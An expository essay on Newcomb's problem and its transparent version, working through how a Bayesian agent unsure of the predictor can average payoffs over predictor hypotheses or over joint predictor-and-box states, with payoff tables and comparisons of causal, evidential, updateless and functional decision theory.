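# Bayesian Agents on Newcomb-Type Problems: Averaging over Predictors, over Joint Predictor and Box States, and Minimising over Credal Sets

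## Newcomb's problem, its transparent version and what the agent is unsure of

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know how things will turn out. A predictor guesses whether an agent will take one box or two, and puts a large prize in one of the boxes or leaves it out, depending on the guess. The agent then chooses. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick, who heard of it at a cocktail party according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), published it in 1969. He returned to it in 1974 and 1993 (Schmidtz and Wright, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, 2008). After fifty-seven years of debate, there is still no consensus (Neal, *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, 2026).

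In the usual statement of the problem, the agent knows exactly how good the predictor is. A less informed agent might wonder whether the predictor is as good as people claim, whether the organisers fill the box for everybody, or whether nobody has ever put money in it. A Bayesian agent gives each possibility a probability and acts on an average, but it can take that average in more than one way, and different ways can lead to different choices. Some theorists think the agent should not average at all.

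### Two boxes and two arguments

One box is transparent and holds a small prize, K = $1,000. The other, the large box, is opaque and holds either a large prize, M = $1,000,000, or nothing. The agent can take either the large box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, the predictor puts M in the large box if it predicts one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it predicts two-boxing. Nobody changes the contents after that. The agent knows all of this, but not what the prediction was.

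The payoffs, in dollars, depend on the act and on the box state, meaning whether the large box is full or empty in this round:

| Act | Large box full | Large box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

The argument for two-boxing compares the rows one column at a time. Whether the box is full or empty, taking both pays K more. An option dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better, and it seems foolish to pick a dominated option when the money is already either in the box or absent.

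The argument for one-boxing needs a figure for the predictor's accuracy. Nozick gave none (his chooser has "enormous confidence" in the predictor), but Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use 99 per cent in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent that takes one box then has a 99 per cent chance of M, for an expected value of $990,000. An agent that takes both has a 1 per cent chance of M + K and a 99 per cent chance of K alone, for an expected value of $11,000.

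The two arguments conflict even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin flip. If the predictor is right with probability R whichever choice the agent makes, one-boxing is worth R × M and two-boxing is worth (1 − R) × M + K. One-boxing is therefore worth more whenever R exceeds 1/2 + K/2M, which is 0.5005. Here and below, arithmetic without a named source comes directly from the payoffs.

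Neal points out that a predictor of moderate accuracy could work from ordinary statistical patterns in people's histories, and in that case he thinks the agent should take both boxes. But he argues that a nearly perfect predictor could only work by simulating the agent's thoughts, so that the agent could not tell whether it was the original or the simulation, and then even a causal reasoner should take one box. This argument depends on a view of consciousness that many would dispute. If he is right, though, the correct choice depends on what kind of predictor the agent faces, and an agent that is unsure of the kind is also unsure which choice is correct.

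### Evidence and causes

Each argument relies on a decision theory. Under evidential decision theory, the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility given that the agent performs it. Under causal decision theory, the agent chooses the act that would have the highest expected utility if an outside intervention set the act without changing anything the act does not cause. In the notation of *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026), where A is the act and U is utility, the evidential agent maximises E(U | A = a) and the causal agent maximises E(U(a)).

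In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads. The result is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, but it does not cause that outcome. Similarly, one-boxing is evidence that the box contains the million dollars, but does not cause the money to be there. The causal agent therefore uses the same probability p that the box is full for both acts. The expected payoff is pM for one-boxing and pM + K for two-boxing, so two-boxing is better by K whatever the value of p.

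One-boxers answer that they end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Some offer a compromise, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, in which a rational person would cultivate a disposition to one-box before meeting the predictor, although one-boxing would still be irrational when the time comes. They thereby concede that the best disposition may not lead to the best act, so an agent has to settle which of the two it is evaluating.

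The agent also has to settle what counts as a state. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* requires the states in a decision table to be independent of the acts. The box state meets this requirement if independence means causal independence, but not if it means probabilistic independence. Suppose the columns are instead "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". One-boxing then pays M if the predictor is right and 0 if it is wrong, while two-boxing pays K if it is right and M + K if it is wrong, so neither row dominates the other. This changes the possibilities the agent averages over but leaves the boxes and the money the same.

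### Making the large box transparent

In Transparent Newcomb, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Drescher, both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether M is there before choosing.

The old rule, "Fill the box if and only if the agent will take one box", no longer works when the agent can see the contents, because its act may depend on them. A contrary agent, for example, takes both boxes when the large one is full and only one when it is empty, so the predictor breaks the rule whether it fills the large box or leaves it empty. An agent with the opposite habit takes one box when the large one is full and both when it is empty. Either choice by the predictor then satisfies the rule, so the rule doesn't determine whether the box should be filled.

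The remedy is to specify which observation the prediction is about. Under the full-box rule, the predictor fills the box if and only if the agent would take one box on seeing it full. This prediction concerns what the agent would do on seeing a full box, even if it never sees one. What the agent does on seeing an empty box has no effect on whether the box is filled. Under the empty-box rule, the predictor fills the box if and only if the agent would take one box on seeing it empty. Yudkowsky and Soares use the full-box rule, which is the standard case from here on.

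Evidential and causal theorists, who disagree about the opaque box, both take two boxes in the transparent version, because once they see the million they are comparing $1,001,000 with $1,000,000. An accurate predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, so they get only $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares think taking both boxes is a mistake. Under their functional decision theory, the agent asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, counting the effect of that output on anyone who predicts it, and so it leaves the $1,000 behind even when it sees the million. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that causal and evidential agents would themselves commit to one-boxing if given advance notice, and that an evidential agent would pay to wear a blindfold.

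They acknowledge that most people favour taking both boxes here. They also compare the problem with Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if she predicts that the traveller will pay $1,000 on reaching the city. They observe that the two problems have the same structure, yet some philosophers would pay the driver and still take both boxes. The comparison shows that these philosophers must give up one of the two intuitions, but not which one, since a consistent causal theorist can also refuse to pay the driver.

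Intuitions about the transparent case do not fully match the theories either. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, found that many of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class would also take one box when both were transparent, even though evidential decision theory favours taking two. They reasoned that committing to one-boxing makes the million likely to be there. This is a reason to adopt a plan of one-boxing, but the students used it to justify the act itself.

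### Acts and policies

An act is what the agent does at the moment of choice: take one box or take both. A policy is a plan that fixes an act for every observation the agent might make. With an opaque box there is only one thing to observe, so choosing a policy and choosing an act amount to the same thing. With a transparent box there are two observations and two acts for each, which gives four policies. In the codes below, F stands for a full box, E for an empty one, and each digit is the number of boxes the agent takes:

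- F1E1: one box whatever the agent sees.
- F1E2: one box if the large box is full, both if it is empty.
- F2E1: both if it is full, one if it is empty (the contrary agent).
- F2E2: both boxes whatever the agent sees.

### Three predictors the agent might be facing

One of Neal's conditions for the standard problem is that participants believe they know the whole setup, including the predictor's accuracy, and ignore the chance that they are wrong. Without this condition, the agent needs hypotheses about the predictor. A predictor hypothesis is a rule that gives the probability that the large box is full for each policy the agent might have. Three hypotheses are enough to show the disagreements. The accurate predictor correctly works out what the agent would do on seeing a full box and follows the full-box rule. The always-fill predictor puts M in the large box whatever the agent's policy,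 and the always-empty predictor leaves the box empty whatever the policy.

The payoffs of the four policies under the full-box rule, in dollars, are:

| Policy | Accurate | Always-fill | Always-empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1E1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| F1E2 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| F2E1 | 0 | 1,001,000 | 0 |
| F2E2 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

In the accurate column, an agent with F1E1 or F1E2 would take one box on seeing M, so the predictor fills the box and the agent gets M. An agent with F2E1 or F2E2 would take both on seeing M, so the predictor leaves the box empty. The agent then acts on the second half of its policy. F2E2 takes both boxes and gets K, while F2E1 takes only the empty box and gets nothing. In the other two columns the box state is the same for every policy, so taking both boxes is worth an extra K.

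We can rule out F1E1 and F2E1. F1E2 never does worse than F1E1 and beats it by K when the predictor always leaves the box empty. F2E2 never does worse than F2E1 and beats it by K under both the accurate and the always-empty predictor. The remaining policies, F1E2 and F2E2, differ only in what the agent does on seeing a full box. F1E2 earns $999,000 more than F2E2 under the accurate predictor, $1,000 less under always-fill, and the same under always-empty. Neither dominates the other, so the choice depends on how the agent handles its uncertainty.

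The rows F1E1 and F2E2 also give the payoffs of one-boxing and two-boxing in the opaque version, because an agent with either policy ignores what it sees. In the opaque version, the always-empty predictor no longer produces a tie, and two-boxing earns K more than one-boxing under both inattentive predictors.

A perfect predictor makes some cases impossible, as *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out. An agent that would take both boxes on seeing M never sees M, so an evidential agent working out what to expect in that situation conditions on an event of probability zero. A small error rate removes this difficulty and hardly changes the numbers. If the predictor makes the wrong choice about whether to fill the box 1 per cent of the time, F1E2 is worth $990,010, F1E1 $990,000, F2E2 $11,000 and F2E1 $10,010. The only change in the ranking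 is that F1E2 now beats F1E1 by ten dollars instead of tying with it.

### Priors, likelihoods, posteriors and credal sets

A prior is the probability an agent gives a hypothesis before it sees the evidence. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who has not yet looked outside might give rain a prior of 0.3. A likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. If a neighbour carries an umbrella on 90 per cent of wet days and 20 per cent of dry ones, the likelihood of the umbrella is 0.9 under rain and 0.2 under no rain. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in, and Bayes' rule gives it:

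P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / Σ P(E | H′) P(H′)

Here H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and the sum runs over all hypotheses H′, including H. The townsman sees the umbrella, computes 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), and raises his probability of rain from 0.3 to about 0.66.

In Transparent Newcomb, the agent's evidence is what it sees in the box. Unlike the neighbour's umbrella, this evidence can depend on what the agent plans to do. The likelihood of a full box is 1 under always-fill and 0 under always-empty. Under the accurate predictor, it is 1 if the agent's policy is F1E1 or F1E2, and 0 if it is F2E1 or F2E2. An agent that sees a full box therefore cannot apply Bayes' rule without assuming something about the policy it is trying to choose.

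All of this assumes that the agent can name a prior, but sometimes it has no good grounds for choosing one. It can then use a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. For example, a mechanic who looks over a second-hand car with no service history might put the chance of a breakdown this year between 5 and 40 per cent and decline to be more exact. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, here the 5 and the 40, and "convex" means that any mixture of two members is also a member. A cautious buyer might budget for a 40 per cent chance of a breakdown.

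An agent facing the three predictors must decide whether to average payoffs and, if so, over what. It could put weights on the columns of the payoff table and average along each row to get a value for each whole policy. It could instead put weights on joint states, each pairing a predictor hypothesis with a full or an empty box, and average the payoff of each single act. Or it could keep a credal set of weightings and rank the policies by their lowest expected value.

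## Averaging over hypotheses about the predictor

Suppose the agent puts its weights on the columns of the payoff table. It gives each predictor hypothesis a prior probability, works out what a policy would earn under each one, and averages the results. The value of a policy π is then

V(π) = Σ P(h) [ q(h, π) u(π, full) + (1 − q(h, π)) u(π, empty) ]

The sum runs over the predictor hypotheses h, and P(h) is the prior weight on h. The term q(h, π) is the chance that the large box is full if h is true and the agent has policy π. An agent with policy π earns u(π, full) if it finds the box full and u(π, empty) if it finds the box empty.

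In this formula, the policy affects what the agent expects to find in the box, but not how strongly it believes in each predictor. Causal theorists can accept that P(h) doesn't depend on the policy. Neal quotes David Lewis's insistence that an agent should weight hypotheses about what depends on what by its unconditional credences, and P(h) is unconditional. But once the agent is in front of the boxes, a causal theorist will not let q vary with the policy, because nothing the agent does can now fill or empty the box. Before the prediction, a causal theorist can let q vary, because adopting a policy can cause the predictor to fill the box.

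This example uses weights of 0.5 on the accurate predictor and 0.25 each on always-fill and always-empty. Each entry below is a dollar payoff from the earlier table multiplied by the weight on that predictor.

| Policy | Accurate | Always-fill | Always-empty | Value of policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1E1 | 500,000 | 250,000 | 0 | 750,000 |
| F1E2 | 500,000 | 250,000 | 250 | 750,250 |
| F2E1 | 0 | 250,250 | 0 | 250,250 |
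| F2E2 | 500 | 250,250 | 250 | 251,000 |

F1E2 beats F2E2 by $499,250. It gains $499,500 in the accurate column and loses $250 in the always-fill column, which is the expected cost of leaving K behind when the organisers would have filled the box anyway.

### How much weight the accurate predictor needs

Let a, f and e be the weights on accurate, always-fill and always-empty. The weighted gaps between the payoffs of F1E2 and F2E2 then add up to

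V(F1E2) − V(F2E2) = a(M − K) − fK

This is positive whenever a/f is greater than K/(M − K), which is 1/999. The weight on always-empty drops out because both policies take both boxes when they see that the box is empty. An agent that is 99.8 per cent sure the organisers fill the box for everybody, and gives the remaining 0.2 per cent to the accurate predictor, should still plan to take one box on seeing M, because that plan is worth $1,000 more on average than planning to take both.

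With an opaque box, the agent cannot check whether the box is empty before choosing, so one-boxing loses K under always-empty just as it does under always-fill. The condition for one-boxing becomes a(M − K) > (f + e)K. Since the three weights add up to 1, this simplifies to a > K/M, or one in a thousand.

The same method gives a threshold for a single predictor of accuracy R, one that makes the right decision about filling the box with probability R whatever the agent's policy. For the opaque box the threshold was 0.5005. In the transparent version, F1E2 earns M with probability R and K otherwise, while F2E2 always gets K and gets M on top with probability 1 − R. Setting the two equal gives

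RM + (1 − R)K = (1 − R)M + K, so R = M/(2M − K) ≈ 0.50025

The margin above one half is about half the margin for the opaque box, because a one-boxer facing an opaque box gives up K every time, while an agent with F1E2 gives it up only on seeing M. If the predictor is only slightly better than chance, the agent sees M about half the time.

A mixture of perfect and inattentive predictors can give the same values as a single imperfect predictor. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, an agent with F1E2 has a 75 per cent chance of a full box and an agent with F2E2 has a 25 per cent chance. A single predictor with R = 0.75 gives the same chances, and so the same values, $750,250 and $251,000. An agent choosing a policy for one round therefore needn't distinguish between the two cases, although the difference would matter if it hoped to learn from earlier rounds.

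### Updating on the box

So far the agent has valued its policies without looking in the boxes. In the transparent version it sees their contents, and a Bayesian would normally update on what it sees. The obvious way to do this is to keep valuing whole policies with the same payoff table but replace the prior weights with posterior ones.

Suppose the agent sees a full box. The likelihood of a full box under the accurate predictor depends on the agent's own policy, so the agent has to assume a policy before it can update.

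If the agent assumes that it takes one box on seeing M, the likelihoods of a full box under the accurate, always-fill and always-empty hypotheses are 1, 1 and 0, and the posterior weights are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Under these weights, F1E2 is worth $1,000,000 and F2E2 about $334,333, so the agent takes one box, as it assumed.

If the agent instead assumes that it takes both boxes, an accurate predictor would have left the box empty, so the likelihoods are 0, 1 and 0 and the posterior puts all its probability on always-fill. F1E2 is still worth $1,000,000, but F2E2 is now worth $1,001,000, so the agent takes both boxes, again as it assumed.

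Neither agent is mistaken about its own situation. If an agent takes both boxes on seeing M, then a full box does show that the accurate predictor wasn't at work. The belief is true given the policy, which is in turn best given the belief. *Anthropic Decision Theory*, a technical report on agents whose decisions are linked, calls beliefs about those links "self-confirming linkings" when they are true if the agents believe them. The agent's assumption about its own policy is self-confirming in the same way.

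The one-boxing answer is more robust than the two-boxing answer. Assuming one-boxing leaves the ratio of a to f where it was in the prior, so the agent one-boxes exactly when the original average favoured it. Assuming two-boxing eliminates the accurate predictor completely, even for an agent that started out 99.99 per cent sure of it, but only if the agent is certain of its own policy and the predictor is perfect. With the weights used here, if the agent assigns a probability above 1 in 1,998 to taking one box when the box is full, the accurate predictor keeps enough weight to make F1E2 better. If the predictor errs 1 per cent of the time, an agent that assumes two-boxing and sees a full box still has a posterior of about 2 per cent on that predictor. F1E2 is then worth about $999,804 and F2E2 about $981,588, so the agent takes one box, contradicting its assumption. An error rate of about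 1 in 2,000 is enough to cause this.

Adding a little doubt does not always fix reasoning of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar weakness in evidential decision theory and credit the observation to Wolfgang Spohn. An agent that is certain of its own act cannot condition on any other, so a strong enough prior can make it do anything. They then give an example with some doubt, in which an agent can take $1 or $100 and there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will flip its choice. If that happens, the agent needs a $1,000 check-up. If the agent believes that it nearly always takes the $1, then taking the $100 is evidence that a ray has struck, so it takes the $1 and confirms the belief.

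The figure of $334,333 is also odd. The agent uses the full box as evidence when weighting the hypotheses about the predictor, but then calculates the payoff of F2E2 partly by supposing that an accurate predictor has left the box empty. The agent can already see that the box is full.

In a later round both difficulties disappear. The predictor will fill the box again in response to the agent's policy at that time, so the whole payoff table applies. The likelihood now depends on the policy the agent had when it saw the first box, which is already fixed. Suppose an agent with F2E2 finds the box empty. Its posterior is 2/3 on accurate and 1/3 on always-empty, under which F1E2 is worth $667,000 and F2E2 only $1,000. This is a strong reason to change policy before the next round, but it gives no reason to change in the present round, since both policies prescribe taking both boxes when the box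 is empty.

### Updateless and functional decision theory

One way to avoid the problem is for the agent to keep its prior fixed and use the observation only to select which part of its policy to carry out. Wei Dai proposed such an agent in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, the post appeared on 13 August 2009 and the name "updateless decision theory" came later.

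Dai considers a decision algorithm with source code S, which receives an input X (all its memories and sensory data) and must return an output Y. The world is a program that calls S. If the agent doesn't know which program it lives in, it puts a probability distribution over the candidates, at least in the simple case where its preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another. It then works out how each program would run if S returned Y on input X, and picks the output with the highest expected utility. Copies and predictions of S need no separate treatment, since anything that computes the same function must give the same answer.

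The three predictor hypotheses can be written as such programs. The accurate program runs S on the input "full" to decide whether to fill the box, then runs S again on the box's actual contents. The always-fill program runs S once, on "full", and the always-empty program runs it once, on "empty". An agent that receives the input "full" can therefore ignore the always-empty program, which never calls S with that input and so isn't affected by the agent's output. Dai points out that the agent doesn't need to set the probability of such programs to zero and rescale the rest. This is why e dropped out of the condition a/f > 1/999 without any updating.

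Dai uses an urn example to show that an agent that never updates can still act as if it learns from evidence. The urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent predicts the colour of each ball drawn and is scored with a logarithmic rule. The function from histories to predictions with the highest expected score sets the probability of red to the proportion of red balls still in the urn: 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, 3/8 after two. A Bayesian who updated after every draw would give the same probabilities. Choosing a whole plan in advance matches ordinary updating here because the agent's predictions don't affect which ball is drawn, whereas in Transparent Newcomb the plan does affect what the agent sees.

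Dai's first version chose one output for one input. A later version, set out in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011), chooses the whole mapping from inputs to outputs. The agent computes the expected utility of every mapping before it considers any input, keeps the best one, and then looks up that mapping's output for the input it receives. Replacing world programs with predictor hypotheses gives the formula at the start of this section.

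Functional decision theory leads to the same calculation by different reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares apply it to a predictor that is accurate with probability 0.99 and otherwise does the opposite of what it should. Their agent, Fiona, sees a full box and considers what would follow if her decision function returned "one box" or "two boxes" on this input. Let z be the probability that she would take both boxes on seeing an empty one. Returning "one box" is then worth $990,000 + $10z, and returning "two boxes" is worth $10,010 + $990z (the paper misprints the first term of the second sum). One-boxing is better for every value of z, so what Fiona would do on seeing an empty box makes no difference to her choice on seeing a full one. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless say in a footnote that they prefer to have the agent choose among whole policies, because it matters in some problems with several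 agents.

Her calculation averages over an accurate predictor and a contrary one, and the contrary one changes the condition considerably. It fills the box for F2E2 and leaves it empty for F1E2, so F1E2 earns M less. If c is the weight on the contrary predictor, F1E2 wins when a(M − K) > fK + cM. A contrary predictor therefore counts against one-boxing about as much as an accurate one counts in favour, while an inattentive one hardly counts against it. The threshold of 1/999 holds only if the agent has ruled out, or nearly ruled out, contrary predictors.

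Dai's proposal and functional decision theory both leave open how an agent works out what depends on its decision. Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that estimates how the programs would run if S gave a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares assume a graph of what depends on the agent's decision function, and say that inferring such a graph from observation is perhaps the largest problem the theory still faces. In the three-predictor problem, q(h, π) encodes these dependencies, and the hypotheses supply its values by definition. An agent facing a real predictor would have to work out those values itself.

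### The predictor's extra data

A real predictor works from data, and the agent may have views about how good the data are. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, uses these views to derive an exact condition for taking only the opaque box. He separates the part of the agent that forms beliefs from the part that makes decisions, so the agent can be uncertain about what it will do. The predictor is a Bayesian with the same prior as the agent, all of the agent's data and possibly more. It assigns probability ω to the agent one-boxing, then fills the opaque box with probability ω.

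The agent doesn't know ω. Let p be its own probability that it will one-box, which must equal its expectation of ω, and let σ² be the variance it assigns to ω. If it learned ω it would adopt it, because the predictor knows everything it knows. So for a given ω, the probability that the box is full and the agent one-boxes is ω × ω. Averaged over ω this is p² + σ², and dividing by p gives

P(full | one-box) = p + σ²/p

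A similar calculation gives

P(full | two-box) = p − σ²/(1 − p)

The gap between the two is σ²/(p(1 − p)), so one-boxing is at least as good as two-boxing when σ²/(p(1 − p)) ≥ K/M.

The left-hand side measures the fraction of the agent's uncertainty about its own act that the predictor's extra data would remove. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or two. If it expects ω to be either 0.6 or 0.4, the ratio is 0.04, well above the threshold of 0.001, so it should one-box. If it expects either 0.51 or 0.49, the ratio is 0.0004, so it should two-box. According to Hoang, an agent should two-box if it thinks the predictor has no extra data, and one-box if it thinks the predictor's data nearly determine its act.

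The cut-off of 0.001 is the same as the one found above for the weight a with an opaque box, because in both cases one-boxing raises the probability of a full box by some amount and the agent asks whether that increase is worth K. Hoang's agent conditions on its act, as an evidential agent does, so it must be uncertain what it will do, and his result does not cover an agent for which p is 0 or 1. An agent averaging over predictors does not need to assign probabilities to its own choice. Hoang also leaves open the more realistic case in which each side has data the other lacks.

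Hoang also shows that an agent's expectations about itself can undermine its choice as well as support it. In one case, there are two closed boxes, and a predictor knows the probability the agent gives to picking each. The predictor puts the prize in the first box to which the agent gives a probability of one half or less. Whatever the agent expects of itself, it must therefore give a probability of at least one half to picking the empty box. With n boxes, the probability of a bad choice is at least 1 − 1/n. He concludes that no decision algorithm can always choose the act that looks best by the agent's own conditional expectations.

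### The box in plain sight

An agent with F1E2 sees a million dollars and a thousand dollars, is free to take both, and leaves the thousand. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical essay, calls taking both the rational choice here because it guarantees $1,000 more. Gibbard and Harper described a variant in 1978 that makes this objection even harder to answer. The subject takes the contents of the opaque box and learns what they are before deciding whether to take the thousand as well. Once the subject has the million, it is difficult to say what refusing the thousand could achieve.

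Averaging over predictors seems to go wrong because it counts cases that the agent can see are not actual. F1E2 comes out ahead because the accurate predictor leaves the box empty for F2E2, but the agent is looking at a full box. Uncertainty about the predictor makes this worse. If the agent knew that the predictor was accurate and never erred, the objection would concern a situation that two-boxers never face, since they would never see M. Once always-fill has some weight, two-boxers can see M, and those who do leave with $1,001,000.

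One reply appeals to precommitment. Before the prediction, even a causal agent with these weights would pay up to $499,250 to bind itself to F1E2, because a binding promise would cause an accurate predictor to fill the box. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational for an agent to bind itself to an act, it is also rational for it to behave predictably as though it had. Binding takes foresight and often money, and an agent that behaves this way gets the benefit without either. They add that a sound decision theory should endorse its own use, whereas a causal agent given the chance would modify itself to stop using causal decision theory in future problems of this kind.

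Causal theorists answer that a promise made beforehand helps to cause the prediction and an act performed afterwards does not, so it is not strange to favour the promise and decline the act. Some of them, including James Joyce according to Yudkowsky and Soares, accept that a rational agent will be inconsistent over time. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a middle position, on which one-boxing is a way of cooperating with one's past self and belongs outside decision theory proper. This leaves the advice to the agent unchanged, but an agent that had no warning of the problem has made no promise, so someone who takes this position still has to explain why a promise the agent merely would have made should bind it.

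The other reply appeals to success and is known as the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. If two-boxing is the better choice, people who do it should end up with more money. Evidential theorists have long used this argument against causal theorists when the box is opaque, but in the transparent version both take two boxes, so an agent with F1E2 can use it against both. David Gauthier generalised the idea in 1986 by proposing that we judge dispositions to choose by the utility they can be expected to bring.

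The usual causalist answer is that the predictor rewards irrationality. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, thinks this is wrong as it stands, because the predictor rewards a predicted act, however the agent arrives at it. He reads Gibbard and Harper, and Lewis, as making the more careful claim that the predictor rewards people for one-boxing, which happens to be irrational. On that reading, they should accept that rational agents end up poorer.

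Greene traces the dispute to a choice between two experiments. The first would test acts by holding the prediction fixed and varying what the agent does, and taking both boxes would always bring in $1,000 more. The second would test decision theories by giving different theories to different agents, letting the predictor examine them all, and comparing their wealth at the end, when the one-boxers would easily be richer. He thinks each experiment has its uses, but he favours testing theories because he thinks rationality should not handicap an agent with accurate beliefs.

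Greene's method also shows how to ask the question when the agent is unsure of the predictor. He proposes imagining an experiment in which the real chances match the agent's credences. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, half of the predictors would be accurate, a quarter would always fill the box and a quarter never would. Agents with F1E2 would average $750,250 and agents with F2E2 would average $251,000, the same values that averaging over predictors assigns. If every predictor instead always filled the box, the two-boxers would be richer and could ask the question themselves.

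Even in the original mixture, two-boxers do better among the agents who see a full box. Out of every hundred agents with F1E2, 75 see a full box and leave with $1,000,000. Out of every hundred with F2E2, only 25 see one, but they leave with $1,001,000. An agent that sees a full box already knows that it belongs to one of these two groups, and the success argument by itself gives it no reason to care how many others saw an empty box.

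## Averaging over joint states of predictor and box

An agent already standing in front of the boxes may see no point in valuing whole plans. It has one act left to choose, and what that act pays depends only on whether the large box is full. It can therefore list the situations it might be in, put a weight on each, and average the payoff of each act over the list. Each situation is a joint state: a predictor hypothesis together with a box state. The value of an act is then

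V(act) = Σ w(h, s) u(act, s)

The sum runs over the predictor hypotheses h and the box states s. Each joint state has weight w(h, s), and u(act, s) is what the act pays when the box is in state s. Three hypotheses and two box states give six combinations, but an always-fill predictor never leaves the box empty and an always-empty predictor never fills it. The four remaining joint states are (accurate, full), (accurate, empty), (always-fill, full) and (always-empty, empty).

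The formula does not specify where the weights come from. The agent can use the same weights for both acts, condition them on the act, or compute them from its policy, and the act it chooses depends on which method it uses.

### The same weights for both acts

To fix the weights in advance, the agent needs a probability r that an accurate predictor has filled the box, which amounts to a forecast of its own behaviour. With prior weights of 0.5 on accurate and 0.25 each on always-fill and always-empty, the total weight on the box being full is p = 0.25 + 0.5r. As for any causal agent, one-boxing is then worth pM and two-boxing is worth pM + K. These values are $500,000 and $501,000 if r is 0.5, and $750,000 and $751,000 if r is 1.

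The gap is K whatever the prior. Two-boxing pays K more in every joint state, so

V(two boxes) − V(one box) = Σ w(h, s) K = K

because the weights add up to 1. An agent with fixed weights can leave them all blank and still know what to do, and looking into the box doesn't change its choice.

### Weights conditioned on the act

An evidential agent evaluates each act by weighting the joint states by their probabilities given that act. Suppose for now that the act is no evidence about which kind of predictor the agent faces. If the agent takes one box, both the accurate predictor and always-fill have filled it, so the full box has a weight of 0.75 and the act is worth $750,000. If it takes both boxes, only always-fill leaves a full box, so the weight falls to 0.25 and the act is worth $251,000. The agent therefore takes one box.

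If the agent sees that the box is full before it chooses, it can rule out every joint state in which the box is empty. Its act can still be evidence about the predictor, since an agent that takes both boxes has reason to think the predictor is not the accurate one. But each act pays the same under either predictor. Taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,001,000, so the agent takes both.

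The act is not always neutral between the hypotheses. In what Neal calls the impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor doesn't examine anyone individually. It estimates what share of the population would take one box, fills the box for everybody if one-boxers are the majority, and fills it for nobody if they are not. Participants know that the share is either R or 1 − R but not which. A participant who thinks both equally likely, and regards itself as typical, can treat its own act as a sample of one. If it takes one box, the probability that one-boxers are the majority is

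0.5R / (0.5R + 0.5(1 − R)) = R

With R = 0.8, act-conditioned weights make one-boxing worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. Yet the agent knows that it faces either always-fill or always-empty, and neither responds to its policy. An agent that averages over predictors gives each a weight of 0.5 and values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000, so it two-boxes, as the causal agent does. It would one-box, as the evidential agent does, only if it thought that the other participants' choices depended on its own policy, perhaps because they all reason in the same way.

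### Weights computed from the policy

The agent can also average over joint states of h and the box, using weights that depend on the policy. Under policy π, the state with h and a full box has weight P(h) q(h, π), where q(h, π) is again the chance of a full box, and the state with h and an empty box has weight P(h)(1 − q(h, π)). The agent multiplies each weight by what the policy earns in that state and adds the results.

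This sum equals the average over predictors. The proof needs only the law of total expectation, by which an overall average is the weighted average of the averages within each group. The mean height in a school, for example, is the mean of the class means, weighted by class size. Applied to the predictor hypotheses and then to the box states within each hypothesis, the law gives

E(U | π) = Σ P(h) E(U | h, π)

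= Σ P(h) [ q(h, π) u(π, full) + (1 − q(h, π)) u(π, empty) ]

= Σ w(h, s; π) u(π, s)

The middle line is the formula for averaging over predictors, and the last line is the average over joint states. The first line assumes that the policy provides no evidence about which hypothesis is true, so that P(h | π) = P(h). These weights differ from the evidential ones in the impersonal problem because of that assumption.

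The usual numbers illustrate the result:

| Joint state | Weight under F1E2 | Contribution | Weight under F2E2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, full | 0.5 | 500,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate, empty | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Always-fill, full | 0.25 | 250,000 | 0.25 | 250,250 |
| Always-empty, empty | 0.25 | 250 | 0.25 | 250 |
| Total | 1 | 750,250 | 1 | 251,000 |

These totals match those from averaging over predictors, so averaging over joint states can recommend one box. Averaging over predictors can also recommend two boxes. If an agent averages over the three predictors but holds the chance of a full box at 0.5 for every policy, F1E2 is worth $500,500 and F2E2 $501,000. The agent's choice depends on whether the weight on "accurate, full" may fall from 0.5 to 0 when it considers a different policy, not on how many things it sums over.

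### Where one-boxing gets lost

Suppose an agent computes its weights from its policy, sees a full box, and then updates. Bayes' rule discards the joint states with an empty box and divides the remaining weights by their total, so that they add up to 1 again. The value of a policy becomes

V(π | full) = Σ P(h) q(h, π) u(π, full) / Σ P(h) q(h, π) = u(π, full)

The payoff u(π, full) is the same for every hypothesis, so it comes out of the sum, and everything else cancels.

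For F1E2, the numerator is 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000 and the denominator is 0.75. For F2E2, the numerator is 0.25 × $1,001,000 = $250,250 and the denominator is 0.25. F1E2 is ahead by $499,750 before the division but behind by $1,000 after it. Its advantage came entirely from how often it leads to a full box, and the division removes that factor.

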